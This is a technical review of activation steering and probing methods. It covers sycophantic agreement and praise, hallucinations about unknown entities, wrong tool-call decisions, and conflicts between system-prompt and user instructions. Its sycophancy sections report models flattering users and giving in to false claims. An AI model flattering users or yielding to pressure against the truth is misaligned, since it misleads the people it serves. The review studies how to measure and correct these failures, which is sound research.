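Two reasonable methods can identify different components for the same behaviour. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applied two attribution methods to models that grade text, and compared the 200 highest-ranked edges from each. Of all the edges in either set, 42% were in both. For components, the overlap was 54%. Random sets would rarely overlap by more than 6%, so the methods do detect something real, but a large part of each circuit depends on the method.

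The differences can also affect performance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared integrated gradients with ACDC, a slower method that searches for a circuit iteratively. In the four largest of its five models (160 million to 1.4 billion parameters), ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy. Circuits of the same size from integrated gradients kept 2% to 15%, and the method needed many more edges to match ACDC's accuracy. Methods in the same family as integrated gradients did much better on MIB, where the area-based scores give little weight to the smallest circuits.

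Methods that identify only partly overlapping components may each be right. *Judge Circuits* suggests that the models contain several small circuits that can each produce the same judgement. If so, a method can find a real cause of a behaviour and still miss others that would sustain the behaviour after an edit.

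## Behaviours with more than one cause

Before searching for the components behind a behaviour, a researcher has to decide which responses count as that behaviour. Words like "sycophancy" and "hallucination" group responses by how they look to a reader. Two responses that look alike can come from different components, so an edit fitted to one mechanism may leave the other unchanged.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors of one kind, 60 from cause A and 40 from cause B. One edit repairs 80% of the A errors and none of the B errors, for a total of 48. A broader edit repairs 30 of the A errors and 18 of the B errors, which is also 48. Both have an overall success rate of 48%, so that figure doesn't show which errors each edit repaired. After the A-only edit, 40 of the remaining 52 errors come from B, so even a perfect version of that edit could repair only 12 more. If new prompts produced 20 A errors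 and 80 B errors, the A-only edit would repair 16 and the broader one 46, assuming each repairs the same share of A and B errors as before.

Mixed causes also affect how a steering vector turns out. Let $a$ be the average difference in activations between A errors and correct responses, and $b$ the same for B errors. The difference in means over all 100 errors is then

$$v = 0.6a + 0.4b$$

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and equally long, and that repairing an error means subtracting its own vector in full. Subtracting $v$ moves the A errors 60% of the way and the B errors 40%. Subtracting $2.5v$ moves the B errors the whole way, but moves the A errors one and a half times as far as they need to go. Both subtractions also push each error along the other cause's vector. A single vector can therefore reduce both kinds of error, and make the behaviour look as if it has one cause, even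 though no strength suits both.

### Sycophantic agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise share a mechanism. Suppose a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model shows sycophantic agreement if it answers 5 even though it answers 6 when nobody suggests a number. If the user had written 6, the same answer from the model would be genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise means telling the user how brilliant they are, and it can accompany a right or a wrong answer.

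The researchers built their prompts from simple arithmetic and eight sets of facts, such as which country a city is in. They varied the truth of the user's claim independently of whether the response contained praise, and kept only questions the model could answer without a suggestion. They then computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour at every layer.

In Qwen3-30B, the praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with the directions for both sycophantic and genuine agreement at every layer. The two agreement directions were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. They then separated, and their cosine fell to 0.07 by layer 25, which is nearly perpendicular. They moved somewhat closer again from layer 30. An edit against sycophantic agreement in layer 5 would therefore subtract almost as much from genuine agreement, while the same edit in layer 25 would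 barely affect it. In practice, steering only began to have an effect around layer 20.

Vennemeyer and colleagues steered at one layer at a time and measured how often each behaviour occurred. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over all layers. The last column gives the share of layers where the intended change was at least 3 points and at least three times the largest unintended change (counting unintended changes below 1 point as 1 point).

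| Model | Behaviour steered | Intended change | Largest unintended change | Share of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
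| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 0.63 |

These results are good evidence that praise is separate from agreement. Strengthening sycophantic agreement hardly increased praise, even though praise had room to rise.

The small unintended changes are much weaker evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Because the model knew all the answers, it agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones before steering, so steering could only increase sycophantic agreement and reduce genuine agreement. If both relied on a single agreement signal, strengthening it would increase agreement with false claims, but agreement with true claims was already at its maximum. Weakening it would reduce agreement with true claims, but agreement with false claims was already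 close to zero. One shared mechanism could therefore produce the same small unintended changes.

Two harder tests partly avoid this problem. One used questions that invite misconceptions, such as what is under Denver Airport, with the user suggesting an answer. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs, so steering could either raise or lower the rate. The vector for sycophantic agreement changed its target 4.5 times as much as it changed anything else. For the genuine agreement vector, the ratio was 2.9.

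In the other test, the user kept pressing a false belief over several turns. Adding the sycophantic vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine agreement vector. But the two vectors had similar effects on how often the model changed its position, adding 0.14 and 0.10 reversals per conversation respectively. Together with the geometry, these results suggest that the two kinds of agreement are at least partly separate in later layers.

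Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed the directions of the other two behaviours from the residual stream before steering, and the remaining part of each vector still changed its target behaviour. These results don't directly show what happens when a developer tries to reduce sycophancy in a model that both flatters and gives in, because the main experiment induced these behaviours in models that rarely showed them.

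Earlier researchers reduced "sycophancy" with a single vector. Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that this is consistent with these findings, because a difference in means overlaps with each of the behaviours mixed into its examples, as $v$ did with $a$ and $b$ above. They warn that such a vector may fix only one form of sycophancy, or make the model less willing to agree with users who are right.

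Praise and agreement may each need to be split further. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, distinguishes praise of the person, the process and the outcome, and finds that most excessive praise is for what the user has produced. A vector fitted to compliments about the person, such as "You are fantastic", may not reduce that kind of praise. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) suggests, as hypotheses to test, that a model might agree with users to avoid conflict or to win their favour.

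*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people's judgements of chatbot responses fall into three factors (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement) that share one overall construct. But these ratings measure how responses come across to people. Several mechanisms could produce responses that people rate alike, so the shared construct is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Invented answers and familiar names

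A language model hallucinates when it writes fluent text that is false or unsupported. One cause involves whether the model recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

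They then searched the features of sparse autoencoders for ones that respond to known or unknown names. For each feature, they took the share of known names on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown names. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To avoid features that only recognise, say, famous athletes, they scored each feature separately on the four types of name and chose the one with the highest minimum score. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

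On 100 questions about unknown names, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined some and invented answers to others. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name direction to the stream, the model declined almost all of them. This was a very strong intervention, because the added vector was about twice as long as the stream, whereas Raj used a ratio of 0.2 for comparing layers. Editing the weights so that no component could write along the same direction made refusals much rarer. This is better evidence than the addition result that the unedited model uses the direction to decline.

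The evidence that recognition causes invented answers is weaker. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a related account, in which the model declines to answer by default, but recognising a name can override that default. The model might then invent someone's birthplace because it recognises the name, even if it never learned where the person was born.

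Ferrando and colleagues also studied how the recognition features affect later layers. Certain attention heads normally carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention to the name even when it was known. An edit meant to stop the model from inventing things could therefore also keep it from retrieving facts it has.

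Recognition doesn't explain every false answer. Ferrando and colleagues excluded the questions that a Gemma chat model declined and found a different feature that, measured just before the answer, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. On ordinary text, this feature responds to things that are undisclosed or under investigation. They also cite Yu and colleagues, who proposed two other mechanisms for false answers in 2024. Early MLPs may supply too little information about the subject, or later layers may fail to pick out the right fact.

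A model can give the wrong birth year for a singer for different reasons, and each calls for a different edit. If the model recognises the singer and has stored her birth year, but a later head retrieves the wrong date, strengthening the unknown-name feature might make the model decline to answer. That would lower the hallucination rate, but giving the user the right year would take an edit to the retrieval step. If the model never stored the year, editing the retrieval step can't supply it, and the best the model can do is decline.

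### Wrong decisions about tools

*When Does Correction Become Repair?* describes in more detail what edits do to different errors. Its main benchmark, When2Call, gives a model a request and some tools, such as a flight search. The model has to call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly or decline. The study treats each combination of right and wrong action as a separate type of error, such as calling a tool when the model should have declined.

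For each type of error, a linear probe estimates from the activations whether the model is about to make it. If the probe predicts the error, the model runs again with a vector for that type added to an MLP's output. Otherwise, the model's first decision stands.

Using a separate vector for each type of error proved important. In Qwen2.5-7B, the three most common types made up about 78% of errors, and the cosines between their vectors ranged from 0.49 to 0.71. The vectors were related, but not similar enough to assume they were interchangeable. In Phi-3.5-mini, matched vectors produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions on a test set of 548, compared with no steering. Applying one type's vector to another type produced a net loss of 17.

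On a second benchmark, where the only choice is whether to call a tool, Qwen2.5-7B sometimes called a tool needlessly and sometimes failed to call one it needed. Separate edits improved both problems, with average net gains of 8.6 and 13.0 decisions over five runs. A single push towards fewer tool calls would probably have reduced the needless calls but made the missed ones more common.

#### Equal gains with different outcomes

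Net gain is the number of errors an edit corrects minus the number of correct decisions it breaks. A change from one wrong action to another doesn't affect net gain. The study compared two interventions on Qwen3-8B for cases where the model called a tool but should have declined. The test set contained 87 of these errors, and the probe fired on 72. One intervention added a vector to the model's activations. The other shifted only the model's final scores for the possible actions, by a fixed amount.

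| Outcome | Activation edit | Score shift |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped calling the tool | 52 | 58 |
| Correctly declined instead | 38 | 37 |
| Took another wrong action | 14 | 21 |
| Errors corrected, including other types | 40 | 41 |
| Correct decisions broken | 0 | 2 |
| Net gain | +40 | +39 |

The net gains differ by one, but the score shift moved seven more decisions to another wrong action. The difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.189$) and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison, so this doesn't show that activation edits are better in general. On Qwen3-4B, the score shift led to more correct refusals than the activation edit (44 against 37), but it also broke more correct decisions (six against one).

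Correcting one cause of a wrong action can lead the model to another wrong action. Suppose the model scores calling a tool at 5, asking for information at 4 and declining at 3, when it should decline. Lowering the tool's score by 2 makes the model ask for information, because the edit corrects the tool's excessive score but leaves the score for declining too low. Raising the score for declining by 2.5 instead would have made the model decline.

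The same change can also be right for one request and wrong for another. Suppose an edit makes the model ask for more information instead of searching for flights. That is correct if the user forgot to name a departure city. If the user wants a flight's status and no tool can provide it, the model should decline, so the edit replaces one error with another. If the request was already complete, the edit replaces a correct search with an unnecessary question.

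In Phi-3.5-mini, across all types of change, the edit corrected 107 errors, changed 46 others to a different wrong action, and broke 52 correct decisions, for a net gain of 55. It broke more than half of the 93 correct decisions on which the probe fired, and the share stayed above half even when the probe fired only at a confidence of 0.9 or more.

#### Evidence for a repair

Before the final tests on three models, *When Does Correction Become Repair?* fixed ten conditions for calling an edit a repair. In all three models, the chosen vector did better than all 59 random vectors of the same length, but only Qwen3-8B met all ten conditions. Qwen3-4B had a net gain of 39, almost the same as Qwen3-8B, but of the 64 decisions that moved away from the original error, only 37 moved to the right action. The 95% interval for that share was 46% to 70%, so the true share moving to another wrong action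 could be half or more. In Gemma-2-9B, only 27 decisions moved away from the original error, and 17 of them moved to the right action.

The successful edit, in Qwen3-8B, broke no correct decisions, but the probe fired on only six of them. The true rate of damage on such decisions could therefore be as high as 39% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval).

#### Decodability and the choice of layer

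The study compared layers on a single type of error, in which Qwen2.5-7B answered directly when it should have declined. Probes did equally well at layers 16 and 20, but steering worked much better at layer 20. At layer 16, the average difference between errors and correct decisions was almost exactly perpendicular to the main direction in which the activations varied (cosine 0.0002), which the study gives as the reason steering failed there.

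A probe can perfectly separate errors from correct decisions if the errors all lie near 0.1 on some coordinate, the correct decisions lie near −0.1, and the spread within each group is small. But moving an error by 0.2 along that coordinate, to where the correct decisions lie, may have little effect on what later layers compute.

### Matching aids to an agent's failures

*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies matching to agents, which are models that carry out tasks over several steps. The researchers tested aids that do not edit activations, including written instructions, more computing budget, a stronger model, and a richer "harness", the software around the model that can return error messages and allow retries. They labelled the causes of failures before looking at which aids helped. For execution errors, the matching aid was a richer harness,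 which raised the success rate by 9.58 percentage points more than the average of the other aids. For missing knowledge or reasoning ability, a stronger model had an advantage of 64.54 points, but this is weak evidence for matching because a stronger model was the most successful aid for every kind of failure. For failures to follow a procedure, written instructions had an advantage of only 3.77 points, which was not statistically significant. The result for execution errors is more informative, because among aids that kept the same model, the richer harness rescued 33.5% of those failures, compared with 18.4% for the next best. In 59.7% of all comparisons, however, no single aid led to success.

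## Choosing the direction and the layer

After isolating one cause of a behaviour and finding where it acts, a researcher still has to choose a direction and a layer for the edit. A common shortcut is to train a linear probe at every layer, pick the layer where the probe is most accurate, and steer along the probe's weights. These weights are trained to separate two groups of activations. They may differ from the vector needed for steering, which must change an activation from one group so that it affects later layers as an activation from the other would.

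### Reading directions and steering directions

Take two groups of activations, one from prompts where the model calls a tool and one from prompts where it doesn't. Suppose that their averages differ by $m$, and that both groups have the same covariance matrix $S$, which records how much each coordinate varies within a group and how strongly the coordinates vary together. A probe with weights $w$ gives an activation $h$ the score $w \cdot h$. The average scores of the two groups differ by $w \cdot m$, and within each group the scores have variance $w^\top S w$. The best probe makes the squared gap as large as possible relative to the variance:

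$$J(w) = \frac{(w \cdot m)^2}{w^\top S w}$$

Writing $w = S^{-1/2}u$ turns this ratio into $(u \cdot S^{-1/2}m)^2 / (u \cdot u)$, which is largest when $u$ points along $S^{-1/2}m$. The best probe therefore points along

$$w = S^{-1/2}\,S^{-1/2}m = S^{-1}m$$

If both groups follow a normal distribution, no other classifier separates them better. The groups themselves still differ along $m$, which is the difference-in-means vector. A small example shows how far apart the two directions can be:

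$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad m = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1}m = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The probe points along $(1, -0.9)$, and its cosine with $m$ is $1/\sqrt{1.81}$, about 0.74. The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, so it carries no information about the group by itself. But it shares most of its noise with the first coordinate, so subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first cuts the variance of the score from 1 to 0.19. The usual measure of a probe is the AUROC, the probability that a random example from one group scores higher than a random example from the other. The AUROC rises from 0.76 along $m$ to 0.95 along the probe direction.

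If the group averages are at $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, adding $m$ to the first average gives exactly the second average. Adding $(1, -0.9)$ instead gets the first coordinate right but lowers the second coordinate to where the second group has few members.

This does not prove that $m$ is the better steering vector, because the result also depends on what later layers do with the activation. Suppose that they respond to $r \cdot h$ for some fixed vector $r$. A steering vector $v$ of length one then has the effect $r \cdot v$:

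| What later layers read, r | Effect along m | Effect along the probe direction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.74 |
| (1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.14 |
| (1, −0.9) | 1 | 1.35 |

In the last row, the model cancels the noise just as the probe does, and the probe direction steers better. A researcher can't determine which row applies from the geometry of the two groups.

### Comparing directions at equal disturbance

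Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions between the two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (S + \lambda I)^{-1} m$$

A small $\lambda$ gives nearly the full covariance correction, and a large one gives nearly $m$. In the example above, $\lambda = 1$ gives the direction of $(1, -0.45)$, whose cosine with $m$ is 0.91. Sadeghi and Becker measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-group variance per coordinate, which is 1 in the example. They also needed the term $\lambda I$ because $S$ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than activation coordinates, as there were in their case.

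The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. The truthfulness test used true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, and measured how much steering widened the gap in log-likelihood between the true answer and the best false one. The sentiment test used 2,000 Yelp reviews and measured the odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

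An edit that disturbs the model more could win such a comparison by force alone. They therefore measured how far each edit moved the next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

$$K = \text{average over neutral sentences } x \text{ of } \; \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{unedited}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{edited}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Each direction's effect was measured at the strength that gave the same small $K$, similar to the scaled random controls in *SteerCheck*.

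In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probes were near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. Steering was strongest at larger values of $\lambda$, between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. The table gives the effect of steering at $\lambda = \tau$, and at the best $\lambda$ for steering, as a multiple of the effect of the mean difference. The best $\lambda$ was chosen on one half of the held-out data and its effect measured on the other, so that chance in the selection would not inflate the result. The "matched" columns come from a rerun in which the probe and the steering used the same kind of text.

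| Concept and model | At τ | At τ, matched | Best λ | Best λ, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

For truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, a near-perfect probe direction had only a fifth to a quarter of the effect of the mean difference. Much of this gap follows from the angle between the two directions. The directions near the small-$\lambda$ end had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with $m$, and at equal disturbance they could be applied only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly, which was too little to compensate. A prediction based only on the cosine and this relative strength reproduced the shape of the measured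 curves well (correlations of 0.91 to 1.00). It fell short for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, where something perpendicular to $m$ must also have changed the model's choice of words.

The matched results are evidence against treating the mean difference, or any other point on the path, as the best direction in general. In the original sentiment runs, intermediate directions had an advantage of 27% to 56%, but with matched texts it disappeared in two models. In Gemma, removing an instruction from the truthfulness prompt cut the effect of the mean difference from 0.56 to 0.19, and even the direction at $\tau$ then did better. The best steering directions were closer to $m$ than the best probes under every change of text, and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

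The two roles were less distinct for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models toward "unknown" on 4,000 questions about little-known facts, to make them decline instead of guessing. Among wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently, steering with the mean difference raised the abstention rate by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so it worked about as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma. A random direction at equal disturbance raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

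All of this concerns directions computed from the formula. Logistic regression probes trained on few examples can end up with different directions. Two directions with the same $K$ disturb neutral text equally, but they may still disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

### Tool calls and instruction conflicts

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, compared a trained probe with the mean difference. Their models solve problems under headings such as "Reasoning" and "Code". At the marker that opens a heading, the model is about to choose between thinking further and calling a tool. They averaged the activations at this marker for each kind of heading, took the difference between the averages, and added it at the same marker to discourage tool calls.

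On Llama-3.1-70B they gave five vectors the same length, added each at layer 45, and counted tool calls on 200 held-out maths problems:

| Direction | AUROC | Tool calls per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.945 | 0.235 | 0.695 |
| Trained probe | 1.000 | 1.235 | 0.695 |
| Mean difference, rescaled by coordinate | 0.961 | 0.405 | 0.690 |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 | 0.740 |
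| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 | 0.735 |

The probe separated the two headings perfectly, yet it left five times as many tool calls as the mean difference did. It still did somewhat better than the random vector. The rescaled version corrects for the variance of each coordinate but ignores how the coordinates vary together, so it tests only part of the covariance correction. In the two-dimensional example, where both variances are 1, it would have left $m$ unchanged.

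The comparison has no unsteered baseline. In the main maths test, the same model made 3.53 calls per problem without steering, but steering with the mean difference gave 0.82 calls in that test, so its figures may not be comparable with these. The gap between the results for the mean difference and the random vector is the safer measure of the effect.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines conflicts between the user's instructions and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. For example, the system prompt might require JSON, a data format, while the user asks for plain text. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always follows the user, but probes could still predict from its activations which instruction it would follow. The covariance-adjusted direction reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes)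 of 0.97, logistic regression 0.92 and the mean difference 0.81. The mean difference barely improved on a classifier that saw only the type of conflict and the wording style, which reached 0.80. The three directions were poorly aligned with one another, and the cosine between the mean difference and the covariance-adjusted direction averaged 0.02 in absolute value.

The researchers tested steering on four conflicts, each with its two demands in the original arrangement and swapped. Without steering, 0.132 of the coherent responses followed the system prompt. Of the directions they tried at layer 12, the covariance-adjusted one separated the outcomes best, but steering with it raised this share only to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four probes, one trained on each conflict, raised it to 0.530. At a lower strength, the average reached 0.395, while the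 individual probes reached between 0.11 and 0.26.

Averaging may work because it keeps what the probes share. Suppose each probe is the sum of a common vector $c$ and a part specific to its own conflict, and that $c$ and the specific parts are all perpendicular and equally long. A single probe then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $c$, and the average of four has 0.89. This can't be the full explanation, because a single probe trained on all four conflicts together pointed in nearly the same direction as the average but steered less well.

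The gain from 0.132 to 0.530 may overstate how much steering made the model favor the system prompt. When the system prompt asked for plain text and the user asked for JSON, the steered model followed the system prompt 85% of the time, but when the demands were swapped, it almost never did. The conflict between past and present tense was similarly lopsided. A vector that pushed the model toward plain text and one tense could produce these results without changing whose instructions the model prioritizes. The conflicts over list style and opening word are better evidence, because the model usually followed the system prompt even when the demands were swapped.

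Balp-Straffon and colleagues got their best result with a direction built from probes, but they did not steer with the plain mean difference or a random vector, so their study doesn't show whether averaged probes beat the mean difference. In the tool-use study a mean difference worked best, but averaged probes were not tested. Together, the two studies don't support recommending one estimator in general. Comparing several candidates at equal disturbance, on prompts not used to compute them, is a better basis for a choice.

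### When none of the tested directions works

Sometimes every candidate fails. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, navigate a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. A non-linear probe predicted how decided the model was among the four possible moves from the activations over the last 12 tokens of its reasoning. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the measured decisiveness, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning.

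The researchers then added, at the same place, a vector associated with a particular move. It produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of equal length. But the model's choice was not yet fixed. Adding one sentence claiming that the second-choice move was correct switched the choice in every case where the model gave its preferred move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was 0.95 or more.

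The tie with random steering is weaker evidence against probes than it looks, because the probe measured how decided the model was, while the steering tried to change which move it chose. A direction that accurately measures the first need not control the second. Replacing the activations across the whole 12-token stretch with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases, so the activations there had some influence on the move, even though adding a single vector failed to exploit it. Okcu and colleagues also had no vector known to work in this model that they could use to check their method.

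Liu (2026) ran such a check in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. Llama-3.1-8B answered each medical exam question ten times, and Liu labeled long wrong answers "overthinking" if the model got the question right at least six times out of ten. The signal was real but weak. A probe distinguished these answers from other wrong ones with 71.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common kind of error would score 66.7%. The paper's abstract calls the 71.6% figure balanced accuracy, but the body reports a balanced accuracy of 62.3%.

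Liu then tried 29 settings of fixed linear steering on 1,273 test questions, including mean differences, probe weights, several layers at once and small sets of directions. None reliably raised accuracy. Vectors for specific kinds of error changed it by −0.2 points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4). A better probe did not help either. It separated overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy, but steering with it raised the model's accuracy by only 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant, and steering more strongly lowered it by 3.8 points.

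Weak or broken edits are an unlikely explanation. In three settings that Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers, and the same code successfully steered refusals. Erasing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing ten random directions raised it by 0.3 on average. Liu suspects that the direction overlaps with the reasoning that produces correct answers, but acknowledges that the model may need the direction to reason correctly. However, a single test of this size had only about a 20% chance of detecting a real gain, and all 29 tests used the same questions, so they amount to far fewer than 29 independent failures.

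The timing of the signal also matters. The probe read the last token of a finished answer. A probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, scored only 54.4%, close to guessing. A direction measured after a mistake may capture the mistake's consequences, and changing those would not necessarily prevent it. But vectors computed at the end of the prompt didn't help either, so better timing alone was not enough. A small non-linear network trained to edit the activations gained 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers and making 104 correct ones wrong.

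In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) report a mean-difference direction that failed to steer a model. They tested whether Gemma 3 4B distinguishes between a loss on paper and a settled loss when taking risks, as people do. From 756 pairs of prompts, they computed a layer-18 direction that also separated the two situations on new prompts. They added it at strengths from −50 to 150 while the model chose a bet and a level of risk. The median change was zero at every strength. The average bet rose slightly at both positive and negative strengths, though reversing the sign of a direction that controls betting should reverse its effect.

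These pushes may have been too weak. In the larger Gemma-3-12B, Sadeghi and Becker measured activations with a length of about 40,000 at the layer they edited, and used a push of 1% of that length, or about 400. If activations in the 4B model are of similar size, a strength of 150 is less than half a percent of their length. The direction did have a small effect when the model was asked directly whether a loss was settled. It answered "settled" in 19.8% of cases at strength 100, compared with 14.0% without steering and 12.0% at −100. This is only weak evidence, because the test used a slightly different version of the direction and some prompts repeated the instructions by mistake.

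### Choosing a layer

Probe accuracy is a poor guide to which layer to edit because information tends to stay in the residual stream after the model has finished using it. Suppose that layer 8 of a 24-layer model writes a signal for whether a question needs a web search, and that heads in layer 14 read the signal and settle the decision. If nothing erases the signal, a probe can read it from layer 8 to layer 24. But editing the signal can change the decision only after layer 8 has written it and before layer 14 reads it, even though the probe may be just as accurate in later layers.

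The layers where Srivastav could steer the output toward Chinese differed from those that worked for English, so a layer chosen for one edit along an axis needs retesting before it is used for another.

Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer at about 44% of each model's depth before they ran the experiments. When they later checked ten depths, the chosen layer's average AUROC was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model. With scores this close, it would be rash to choose a steering layer by AUROC. In the instruction conflicts, the three kinds of probe were most accurate at layers 14, 20 and 26 of 32, while the successful steering was at layer 12. Using the most accurate probe to choose the layer would have meant editing the model 14 layers later.

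Chen and colleagues measured steering directly instead of using a probe. They added the tool-use vector at each layer in turn and looked for the point where the number of tool calls stopped falling steeply. In five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, that point was 45% to 60% of the way through the layers. That range is a reasonable place to start a search, but they added the raw mean difference at every layer. If those vectors grow with depth, as they did in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, later layers were also steered more strongly, and part of the drop in tool calls comes from that added strength rather than from the choice of layer.

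#### The Linear Accessibility Profile

A full sweep takes a lot of compute when each setting needs many long responses. In April 2026 Billa proposed a guide that takes less compute, the Linear Accessibility Profile, which builds on the logit lens. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though the model ended there. This gives a score for every token at every layer without training.

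For a concept with two possible answers, such as past or present tense, one can compare the scores of two tokens, say "was" and "is". Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the unembedding vectors of these tokens. Leaving aside the rescaling of the stream, the lens at layer $\ell$ gives

$$s_\ell(h) = (u_A - u_B) \cdot h_\ell$$

If $s_\ell$ is usually positive for past-tense examples and negative for present-tense ones, the concept is already in a form the output can use. The lens accuracy is the share of examples that the sign of $s_\ell$ classifies correctly, and plotting it for every layer gives a profile.

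The link to steering follows from the same formula. The average lens scores of the two groups differ by $(u_A - u_B) \cdot m$. Adding $\alpha m$ to the stream changes the lens score by

$$(u_A - u_B) \cdot \alpha m = \alpha\,(u_A - u_B) \cdot m$$

If the past-tense examples have an average score of 3 and the present-tense examples average −1, adding the full mean difference raises any example's score by 4. The residual stream carries this change directly to the output, though later layers can strengthen or cancel it. Adding the direction from an accurate probe is not guaranteed to have this effect, because the probe may use directions unrelated to either token.

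Comparing the lens with a trained probe at the same layer separates three cases. If the concept can be decoded with both, adding a mean difference can affect the output directly. If it can be decoded only with the probe, the information is present but the model would need further computation to express it, so adding a mean difference may not work. If it can be decoded with neither, that layer offers little to steer with. Billa sorts concepts into three similar regimes, and in the least favourable one no linear intervention can reach the concept.

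For binary concepts, the profile predicted steering success well, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. Its correlations with the choice of layer ranged more widely, from 0.63 to 0.92, so the profile is more dependable for deciding whether to steer than for choosing the layer.

The right score is less clear for behaviour that unfolds over a whole response. Refusals often open with a few stock words that the lens can detect, but verse and sound medical reasoning have no such tokens. Liu adapted the profile to overthinking and found that the direction pointed to an incoherent set of tokens at every layer. The lens distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 58.6% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the probe. Steering also failed, which is consistent with the poor lens result.

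That agrees with Billa's account, but it is one case, and Liu applied the profile to a direction that had already failed. A low lens score may also only mean that the wrong tokens were chosen. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues made models answer in verse by adding mean differences to selected heads, so the lack of a telltale word doesn't rule out steering. A fair test of the profile would be to score a range of open-ended behaviours before seeing which ones steering can change. Until then, the small trial edits described in *Predictive Memory Localization* are a more direct check, because they measure the intended behaviour itself.

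### Variation across models and prompts

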